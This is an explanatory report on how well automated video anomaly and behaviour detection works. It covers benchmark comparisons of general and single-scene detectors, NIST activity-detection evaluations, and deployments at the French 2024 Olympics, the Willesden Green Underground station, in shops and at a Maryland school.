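A security team with a new camera can choose between two kinds of detector. A general detector can be used immediately because its definition of an anomaly comes from labelled incidents or from a language model's training text. A single-scene detector must first learn what is normal from that camera's footage. Researchers have recently concentrated on general detectors, but several of these did little better than guessing when both the place and the kinds of event changed.

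### What researchers have been building

Mumcu and colleagues surveyed 46 papers on video anomaly detection from five major conferences in 2024 and 2025. All describe methods meant mainly for use across many scenes. Twenty of the methods train on weak labels, and 16 rely on what a language model already treats as normal. Only five papers test whether the detector marks the right part of the picture, and none models how normal behaviour varies with location within a scene.

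Despite that zero, some detectors do use local footage. AnomalyRuler, one of the 46, writes its rules from ten normal frames of a place, but those rules apply to the whole picture. The survey also leaves out workshops and preprints, where the two single-scene detectors in Mumcu and colleagues' own test appeared.

Mumcu and colleagues argue that researchers moved away from single-scene detection partly because the older datasets, Ped2 and Avenue, made it look like the easier problem. These datasets contain very few events that are anomalous only because of where they happen, so a detector can score well on them without modelling location.

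### From UCF-Crime to Street Scene

To see how much this matters, Mumcu and colleagues ran four general detectors on Street Scene, where most anomalies are jaywalking, loitering and cycling outside the bike lane. The table gives frame-level AUC.

| Detector | Learns from | UCF-Crime | Street Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | no anomaly training | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | no anomaly training | 0.82 | 0.53 |
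| LAVAD | no anomaly training | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | weak labels | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | the scene's normal footage | – | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | the scene's normal footage | – | 0.67 |

The three detectors without anomaly training scored about 0.5, the same as guessing. This fits how they work, since they rely on a language model's general knowledge, which doesn't include where people normally cross this particular street.

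VERA's AUC of 0.00 on Street Scene results from how Mumcu and colleagues handled tied scores. VERA gives a yes-or-no answer for each frame, and it labelled every frame normal, so the scores were identical and contained no information about which frames were anomalous. Under the usual convention, which counts tied pairs as half, the AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Mumcu and colleagues instead treated the detection rate as zero until the false-positive rate reached 1, which makes the area under the curve zero. A true AUC of 0 would mean that every normal frame scored higher than every anomalous one, and reversing the scores would then give a perfect detector.

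The result is still a complete failure, since VERA raised no alarms. Mumcu and colleagues had even given it an unusual advantage by letting it learn its questions from all the anomalous videos in the Street Scene test set, so it had already been given examples of every event it was supposed to find.

### What the comparison leaves open

The columns of the table differ in two ways, because Street Scene has different anomalies as well as being a new place for the general detectors. A detector that missed every jaywalker might still have caught a robbery on the same street, but Street Scene contains no robberies to test this. The results are therefore better evidence that general detectors miss local anomalies than that they fail on new cameras.

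The AUC on UCF-Crime may also overstate how well detectors work, because some, such as DSANet, get much of their score by telling one video from another. All of Street Scene comes from one camera, so a detector can't raise its score by recognising the kind of place.

Mumcu and colleagues ran the general detectors on Street Scene themselves but took the two single-scene results, and all the UCF-Crime results, from earlier papers. They also have a stake in the outcome, because they developed MLLM-EVAD and one of them, Michael Jones, helped create Street Scene. None of this is likely to explain the 11-point gap between the best general detector and the single-scene ones, but someone else should repeat the test.

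### How good is 0.67?

An AUC of 0.67 means that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one about two times in three. If the scores of normal and anomalous frames follow bell curves of equal width, their centres are about 0.62 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that flags 1% of normal frames catches only about 4% of anomalous ones. A long event gives the detector many chances, so it might catch a larger share of events than of frames. A guard would still either miss most anomalous events or get a great many false alarms.

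The single-scene detectors also mark where the anomaly is, a strength that frame-level AUC doesn't measure. Of the two, Contextual GMM learns the scene by looking for regions of the picture where activity is consistent. MLLM-EVAD uses a multimodal language model to describe the activity in the scene's normal footage, and treats activity that differs from it as anomalous. This is a more sensible use of a language model than having it decide what is normal, because the camera's own footage provides the standard. But MLLM-EVAD scored no higher than Contextual GMM, so its descriptions may be more useful for explaining alarms than for raising the right ones.

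### Telling a model what to look for

If a general model misses local anomalies because it doesn't know what counts as one, giving it a written list of them should help. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025. They cut the test videos of ShanghaiTech and CHAD into clips of one, two or three seconds and asked the model to answer 1 for anomalous or 0 for normal. A clip counted as anomalous if any of its frames did.

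They used 13 prompts, one written by a person and the rest by other language models, and tried each with and without a list of the dataset's anomaly types. The table shows the best-scoring prompts on each dataset, with and without the list.

| Dataset, clip length and prompt | List of anomalies? | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3 s, medium-length GPT prompt | no | 0.09 | 100% | 4.5% |
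| | yes | 0.64 | 81.2% | 53.3% |
| ShanghaiTech, 3 s, short Gemini prompt | no | 0.29 | 82.4% | 17.8% |
| | yes | 0.60 | 80.8% | 47.9% |
| CHAD, 2 s, long Gemini prompt | no | 0.04 | 92.9% | 2.1% |
| | yes | 0.48 | 90.2% | 33.6% |
| CHAD, 1 s, short Gemini prompt | no | 0.27 | 92.7% | 16.3% |
| | yes | 0.40 | 85.9% | 25.8% |

Without a list, the model almost always classified clips as normal. Adding the list raised F1 in all but one of the 78 combinations of prompt, clip length and dataset. On ShanghaiTech, the rise from 0.09 to 0.64 compares two versions of the same prompt. The best score without a list was 0.29, so the list improved the best result by 0.35.

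Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise the events well enough, and that its main problem is a lack of confidence about what to flag. Part of the gain has a simpler explanation. ShanghaiTech treats cycling as an anomaly because its normal footage contains none. The general prompts described anomalies as unusual, unexpected or unsafe behaviour, which wouldn't lead a model to flag someone riding a bicycle. The list supplied this dataset-specific rule, which the model couldn't have guessed.

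This remedy is practical because an operator could write a similar list for a new camera in a few minutes. However, the operator's list would include only what they had thought of, while the dataset's list covers everything in the test. The operator would also have to add any information about location.

Even with the list, recall on CHAD never exceeded 33.6%. The skeleton-based detectors that Rashvand and colleagues tested also did much worse on CHAD than on ShanghaiTech, so CHAD's events may be difficult to recognise even for a system given a list of what to look for. Longer clips generally helped on ShanghaiTech but made little difference on CHAD, and more detailed prompts didn't consistently help on either dataset.

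Gemini's video sampling may have contributed to the low recall. Yao and colleagues chose Gemini because it accepts video directly, which they expected to preserve motion. But if they left its default rate of one frame per second unchanged, the model received only one to three frames of each clip, and a push or a stumble could easily have happened between frames.

These scores are a poor guide to the best current systems, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was a cheap model even when it was new. The gain from naming the anomalies is likely to carry over better than the scores. A stronger model may recognise cycling more reliably, but the prompt still has to specify that cycling isn't allowed.

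### Small models that run on site

A detector for a new camera also has to be fast enough to run on affordable hardware. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* measured the accuracy and delay of several small vision-language models on a computer with two consumer graphics cards. Three were also trained further on 1,610 UCF-Crime videos by low-rank adaptation, which took about 40 hours per model. The table gives their results with a short prompt that defines the task.

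| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Delay per video after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.3% | 89% | 8.1 seconds |
| InternVL3-2B | 50.2% | 91% | 2.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.6% | 90% | 2.6 seconds |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a somewhat larger model, reached 89.9% without extra training, taking 3.7 seconds per video. It reached that score only with the simplest prompt, while three more elaborate prompts gave between 61% and 79%. A team that can't train a model on incidents might therefore do almost as well with a larger one, if it finds the right prompt.

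The delay is for processing a whole video, from which the model receives at most 32 frames. In a four-minute video, that is one frame every 7.5 seconds, so a quick theft may not appear in any of them. Live footage would have to be cut into shorter clips. With one-minute clips of 30 frames, a computer that needs 2.8 seconds per clip could keep up with about 21 cameras, but an alarm could arrive more than a minute after the event began.

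The training and test videos come from the same collection and show the same 13 kinds of event, so the test doesn't measure how well the trained models would do on a camera that records other kinds of anomaly, such as those in Street Scene.

The study also includes LAVAD (77.2% accuracy), VERA (64.5%) and PEL4VAD (87.2%), but their results aren't fully comparable with those of the small models. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 290 videos for these three detectors but only 252 for the small models, which seems to leave out 38 normal videos.

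On one set of footage, VERA caught 98% of the anomalous videos but, judging from its precision, also flagged 100 of the 150 normal ones. On another, Street Scene, it flagged nothing. The teams that ran the two tests set VERA up differently, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, users can't assume that a detector's alarm rate will carry over to their own camera.

### Finding listed activities at an unfamiliar site

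Street Scene changed both the place and the events. The Activities in Extended Video (ActEV) evaluations, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), come closer to changing only the place. Systems search hours of surveillance footage for listed activities, such as someone opening a car door, and report when each one happens. This is activity detection, not anomaly detection, because the developers know the list in advance. It should be easier, since the system doesn't have to work out what is unusual.

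Much of the footage comes from a dataset recorded with more than 100 actors at an urban training centre. *MEVA* (2020), which introduces the dataset, defines the miss rate as the share of activities that a system detects for less than one second or not at all. It measures false alarms as the share of time in which a system reports an activity that isn't happening.

*Argus++* (Yu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) gives results from NIST's 2021 leaderboards for two sites, a known one that developers could study beforehand and an unknown one. With false alarms 2% of the time, the paper's system missed 34.2% of activities at the known site and 54.4% at the unknown one. All nine teams that appear on both leaderboards missed more at the unknown site, by 6 to 20 percentage points and by 13 on average. Some of the increase may come from harder footage, since the two sites had different videos, but the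 consistency across teams suggests that unfamiliar places reduce accuracy.

A false-alarm rate of 2% amounts to about 29 minutes of false detections a day for each activity on each camera.

The measured miss rate also depends heavily on how evaluators count false alarms. On another dataset in 2021, Argus++ missed 30.6% of activities when false detections could take up 15% of the time, and 81.1% when it could raise only 0.15 false alarms a minute. The first limit allows nine seconds of false detections in every minute, which could be nine separate one-second alarms. The second allows about one false alarm every seven minutes, however short it is.

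NIST changed its main measure from time to number of alarms after people reviewed the output of the leading systems. Awad, Fiscus and colleagues (2025) explain in *TRECVID 2024* that developers had learned to split their detections into many short pieces, which improved their scores but overwhelmed the reviewers. Counting each alarm removes the reward for splitting detections.

The 2024 round used this stricter measure, with 20 activities and 16 hours of video from the known site. The table shows the share of activities each team missed at 0.1 false alarms a minute.

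| Team | Had to report when | Had to report when and where |
|---|---|---|
| MLVC HDU | 76.9% | 82.3% |
| hsmw | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| M4D | 96.4% | 98.4% |

Even the best team missed more than three quarters of the activities at a site it could prepare for. The false-alarm limit again applies to each activity separately, so each camera is allowed 144 false alarms a day for one activity and up to 2,880 for all 20. Awad and colleagues found that vehicle activities, such as turning left, were easier to detect than activities involving only people, or people and objects.

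The measure and the test footage were different, so these figures don't mean that systems got worse after 2021. Only three teams took part in the 2024 round, so it may also not represent the best technology of its time. In August 2026, NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* page still showed 2024 as the latest round, so the results don't cover the much stronger video models released since then.

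### Do general detectors catch what matters most?

The case for general detectors is largely practical, and Mumcu and colleagues accept much of it. A company with 500 cameras doesn't want to train 500 models, check that each one's training footage shows only normal activity, and update them when a road layout changes. General detectors avoid this work, and they can recognise common incidents such as fights, burglaries and falls. An operator who only wants to know about those events loses nothing when the detector misses a jaywalker, and may even benefit, since a single-scene detector would also raise alarms for harmless but unusual events.

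This addresses the Street Scene result well, which came from testing general detectors on events that many operators would ignore. It works less well when an ordinary action is the problem, such as parking in front of a fire exit, or when an alarming action is normal, as in the boxing ring.

The reply also depends on detectors catching the serious events, and NIST's 2020 evaluation gives some reason to doubt that they do. *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* (Godil, Lee and colleagues, 2021) ranked 37 activities by how hard they were for ten teams' systems to detect. The two hardest were stealing an object and abandoning a package, both of which matter a great deal to a security guard. Averaged over teams and over false-alarm rates of up to 20% of the time, the systems missed about 84% of each, compared with 25% for riding a bicycle. On video, a theft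 can look like someone picking up their own bag.

Those systems are six years old, and current models may do much better. A fight is easier to see than a theft, so general detectors could be useful for some serious events and nearly useless for others. An operator needs results for each kind of event, which a single AUC for all 13 categories of UCF-Crime doesn't provide.

A general detector also saves less local footage than it seems to. It can run on a new camera without any, but a team must test it there on ordinary days to learn how many false alarms it raises. Measuring alarm rates low enough for a guard to tolerate takes many hours of normal video from that camera, and the team could use the same video to train a single-scene detector. They could then run both, using the general detector for fights and break-ins and the single-scene one for departures from the local pattern, although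 the guard would have to deal with false alarms from each.

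## What happened when behaviour detection was used in public places, shops and schools?

When software monitors live cameras, someone has to check each alarm and decide whether to send anybody. The most detailed public records of this come from France, where police and transport companies used automated video analysis at events around the 2024 Olympics, and from a London Underground station that used a similar system for about a year.

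### What France allowed the software to detect

A law of May 2023 let French authorities run detection software on live security-camera footage at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, but banned facial recognition. A decree then limited the software to eight kinds of situation, which did not include fights or theft. The parliamentary committee report *visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants grâce à l'usage d'outils numériques* (Midy, 2026) lists all eight. A single frame can in principle reveal four of them: a weapon, a fire, a dangerously dense crowd, and a person or vehicle in a forbidden area. The other four depend on what happens over time: an abandoned object, someone on the ground after a fall, a sudden crowd movement, and a person or vehicle going the wrong way.

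Four organisations took part: the Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras but only a few dozen people to watch them. RATP used 830 cameras in 48 stations during the Olympics, about 300 at a time, and Cannes used 17. The software could only raise an alert. A trained officer or employee then checked the picture and decided what to do.

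### Which tasks worked

The table's figures come from the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). RATP's figures cover the Olympics, the Paris police's cover the Paralympics, and SNCF's cover 56 days at six events. An alert counts as correct if the software flagged what it was set to flag, even if nobody needed to know about it.

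| Task | Operator | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in a forbidden area | RATP | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| Someone in a forbidden area | SNCF | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| Crowd too dense | RATP | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Crowd too dense | Paris police | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Going the wrong way | Paris police | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police | 2 | 2 | 100% |
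| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 629 | 206 | 33% |

Most errors in detecting people in forbidden areas had simple causes. A camera flattens the scene, so the head and torso of someone standing on a platform can appear to be over the track. At one Olympic site, moving branches, animals and insects also set off alerts.

Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. The software raised an alert if nobody stood near an object for about a minute, but the owner might be just outside the picture, hidden behind the luggage, or dressed in the same colour as the floor. It also missed abandoned bags when a stranger stood next to them, because it couldn't identify individuals and so couldn't tell whether that person had put the bag down.

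Fall detection performed worst. The Paris police tried it during set-up and dropped it because the software couldn't distinguish people on the ground from any object of similar size. In Cannes, it labelled the pavement as a fallen person. It also couldn't distinguish people who had fallen from people who had chosen to lie down. Wintics, which supplied the Paris police, acknowledged these limits and said they were known when it won the contract.

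The software also failed at tasks that only required recognising an object, when the object was hard to recognise. The fire detectors reacted to headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset. Only Cannes tested gun detection, using software from Videtics because Wintics considered its own not good enough. At the 2024 film festival, the software raised false alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some police officers' guns. It did better at the Christmas market, where the cameras were lower and the set-up was more careful. It detected soldiers' rifles there, but still confused bag straps and pushchairs with guns.

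The software did best on events that users could define by position, number or direction. It did badly when it had to recognise an object in poor conditions or work out what had happened earlier, such as who left a bag or how someone came to be on the ground. Whether a task depended on movement was not a very good predictor of success. Detecting someone going the wrong way, for example, depends on movement, but only on its direction, which a user can specify in advance.

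### Nobody knows how much it missed

Cautious settings partly explain the high shares of correct alerts. Operators often set the software to report a crowd only when it detected more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, and it reported none at the Cannes festival. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it got no such alerts during the Olympics. Such settings can also make the software miss real events, so precision alone is a poor measure of how well it performed these tasks.

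People can measure how many events the software missed only by watching the same footage and recording them, which the operators rarely did. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, and would have liked staff to test the software by leaving bags or walking into forbidden areas. SNCF compared its incident records with the alerts and found no recorded incident of the relevant kinds on the cameras and dates in the trial. This is only weak evidence that the software missed nothing, because staff may not have noticed every incident.

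In one case, the committee had the police check whether the software had missed anything. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris, the software had detected two police patrols entering the monitored area, and the police found that no others had been there that day. The result is encouraging, but two patrols are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

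During the Olympics, RATP's staff received 1,569 correct alerts and passed only 14 of them on to the security control room. Many correct alerts concern people who are allowed to be where they are, such as maintenance workers on the tracks. SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Olympics. Of these, 168 were wrong and 81 were correct but concerned cleaning equipment. SNCF considered the remaining 21, or about 8%, relevant.

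The extreme case was the film festival in Cannes, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about one every 30 seconds around the clock. One officer at a time was on duty to deal with them. The officers got through 25,639, and none required anyone to go to the scene. At later events in Cannes, only one alert led officers to check on the ground, and the suspected weapon was a blunt sword that someone had won at a funfair.

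According to the evaluation, very few interventions depended on the software. The Paris police had one, after someone entered a forbidden area at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF had four during the Olympics and Paralympics, three for people in forbidden areas and one for an abandoned object. RATP sent staff out a few times.

These numbers probably understate what the software could do in ordinary conditions. During the Games, police and volunteers were nearly everywhere, and one camera covered a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The software was more useful on an uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne, which was too large to patrol constantly. RATP also reported that the software halved staff response time after an alert. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the system's practical value was limited but real.

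### From one Olympics to the next

In early 2025, a French Senate review judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. That April, the Constitutional Council blocked the government's first attempt to extend the trial, ruling that the extension was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it, according to a filing by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). A law on the 2030 Winter Olympics then provided for a new trial until the end of 2027.

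Police had asked for more freedom to choose when to use the software. During the Olympics, something damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. Police considered using the software to monitor the spot for anyone who approached, but the law allowed this only for the security of an event, and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers looked through the footage themselves and found that a marten had caused the damage.

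In summer 2026, a security law known as RIPOST extended the trial to 2030 and removed much of this restriction, although the trial had left the software's miss rate unknown. Authorities can now also use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). Each authorisation can last three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat continues. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council approved most of the law on 14 August. In September, the list of places was still unpublished, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue its work.

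### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested a wider range of detectors at Willesden Green, an outer-London Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. It processed video from 24 of the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. TfL's end-of-trial report, *Smart Stations*, records more than 44,000 alerts. The table shows some of the main types. The numbers include alerts from tests in which staff acted out the events.

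| What the software flagged | Alerts | What TfL did |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 | kept the alerts from station staff, to avoid confrontations |
| Entering a closed area | about 7,000 | stopped monitoring one gate |
| Over the platform's yellow line for 30 seconds | 2,194 | kept it |
| On a bench for 10 minutes | 1,953 | kept it |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | switched it off |
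| Unattended items | 76 | kept it |
| Arms raised | 66 | used it in place of aggression detection |

TfL had wanted to detect aggression but couldn't train a model to do it, partly because of the training data required. It settled for detecting raised arms, which often accompany aggression and which staff could also use as a call for help. The system therefore had to recognise a posture, which is visible in a single frame, instead of judging movement. No violence against staff was reported during the trial, so the 66 alerts provide no evidence that detecting raised arms works as a substitute for detecting aggression.

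TfL based some of the time limits for the bench and yellow line alerts on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network. But many people sit on a bench for ten minutes because they are waiting for someone, and TfL doesn't report how many of the people it flagged were at risk. It did find that staff made many more announcements asking passengers to step back from the line.

The "person on floor" detector found several people who had fallen and needed help, so it did better than the French fall detectors. It also flagged people sleeping rough at the entrances and, usefully, people sitting with their legs over the platform edge. This suggests that it mostly recognised a posture rather than the fall itself. That may be good enough for a station supervisor, since anyone on the floor could need attention.

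TfL extended the trial by six months to identify people who repeatedly avoided paying. The software had blurred all faces until then, but TfL removed the blurring for suspected fare evaders. The plan still depended on station staff recognising and reporting repeat offenders, but they submitted only a handful of reports, too few to build a case against anyone.

TfL has since moved towards a narrower task. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* reports that TfL tested software at Custom House station to detect people and objects on the tracks while ignoring trains, and that in 2026 it was looking for other sites for similar trials.

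### How staff responded to the alarms

Too many alerts put people off, even when the alerts were right. At Willesden Green Underground station, the litter detector found every newspaper and paper cup that passengers left behind, which annoyed staff so much that Transport for London turned it off. Another alert accurately detected people walking through a platform gate, but it was unhelpful because trains often ended their journey at the station, and the software reported an intruder each time a driver used the gate.

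Supervisors received about 55 alerts a day and acknowledged just over 60% of them. They acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which included those for the bench and the yellow line. Using the system was voluntary, and responses declined in the last months of the trial. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL then had the system acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour, which lowered the average but didn't get anyone to respond sooner.

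French staff were more positive overall. Five of the six SNCF employees who answered an internal survey wanted the trial to continue, and one told the Comité d'évaluation that false alerts didn't bother him because he could always see why they had happened. The large number of early alerts discouraged some officers in Paris and Cannes. Their opinion improved after Cannes raised the alert threshold and gave its officers a workstation that let them do other tasks as well. During the Olympics, a Paris officer said that the technology might be useful in the future but wasn't yet.

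The software named the type of event but didn't mark it on the picture, which made alerts harder to check. RATP wanted a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole image without being steered towards the software's answer. A marker saves time but may make people less likely to question the alert. SNCF operators also wanted to switch off a camera that kept producing false alarms, but they couldn't do so without a representative of the interior ministry present.

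### Who gets flagged by mistake

Some people were more exposed to errors than others, even though neither system tried to judge people's intentions from their appearance. The French software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still as abandoned objects, and the Comité d'évaluation mentions homeless people in particular. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts about objects during the Olympics, station furniture caused 94 and things like puddles and reflections caused 35, so people caused at most about 39.

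At Willesden Green, the system flagged parents who went through the ticket gates with a child as fare evaders following closely behind another passenger. TfL noticed because alerts rose sharply when children were travelling to and from school. It fixed the problem by having the system ignore anyone shorter than the gate. TfL was lucky that the error had an obvious daily pattern and a simple fix. An error that affects a few people a week would be much harder to notice.

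Rough sleepers triggered alerts in both trials, but for different reasons. In France, the software mistook a person for an object. In London, it correctly detected someone on the floor, and whether the alert did any harm depended on how staff responded. TfL says the alert allowed staff to offer help. These examples show which situations lead to unwanted alerts, but without knowing who passed the cameras, nobody can tell whether the software flags some groups more often than others.

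### Theft detection in shops

Shoplifting is harder to detect than most of what the French trial covered, because it can look like ordinary shopping. The French company Veesion sells software that analyses shoppers' movements for signs of theft. With this kind of software, the shopkeeper receives an alert, reviews the footage and decides whether to act.

La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against behaviour-detection software, says that France's highest administrative court and its data-protection authority, the CNIL, have both found it illegal, but that shops continue to install it widely. According to Midy, the CNIL's position, published in 2022, is that automatic analysis can't be added to the security cameras regulated by French law unless a specific law permits it.

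Midy, who proposed such a law, originally wanted a permanent authorisation. His committee turned it into a trial, and the version adopted by the Assemblée nationale would have run until the end of 2027, only to prevent theft. The committee also required approval by the local prefect, notices for customers and an independent evaluation. The bill then stalled, and in summer 2026 a joint committee of the two chambers removed an amendment that would have added its contents to the RIPOST law.

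Midy presents the trial as a way to find out what the technology really adds for shopkeepers. That is a reasonable argument for testing it, but also an admission that its value is unproven. The closest independent evidence is discouraging, though old. Theft was among the hardest activities to detect in NIST's 2020 evaluation. The French evaluation provides no evidence on theft because the Olympic trial excluded it.

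### A false gun alert at a school

In October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software raised an alert about a student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. BBC News reported that human reviewers found no threat, but that the principal missed this and contacted the school's safety team, which called the police. Armed officers then handcuffed and searched the student.

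Recognising a gun needs only one frame, and the software's mistake resembles the ones in Cannes, where bag straps and outstretched arms caused false alarms. The reviewers caught the mistake, but the police still came because the reviewers' answer didn't reach the person who acted on the alert. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, which may be true of the company's part, since that ended once a person had checked the picture.
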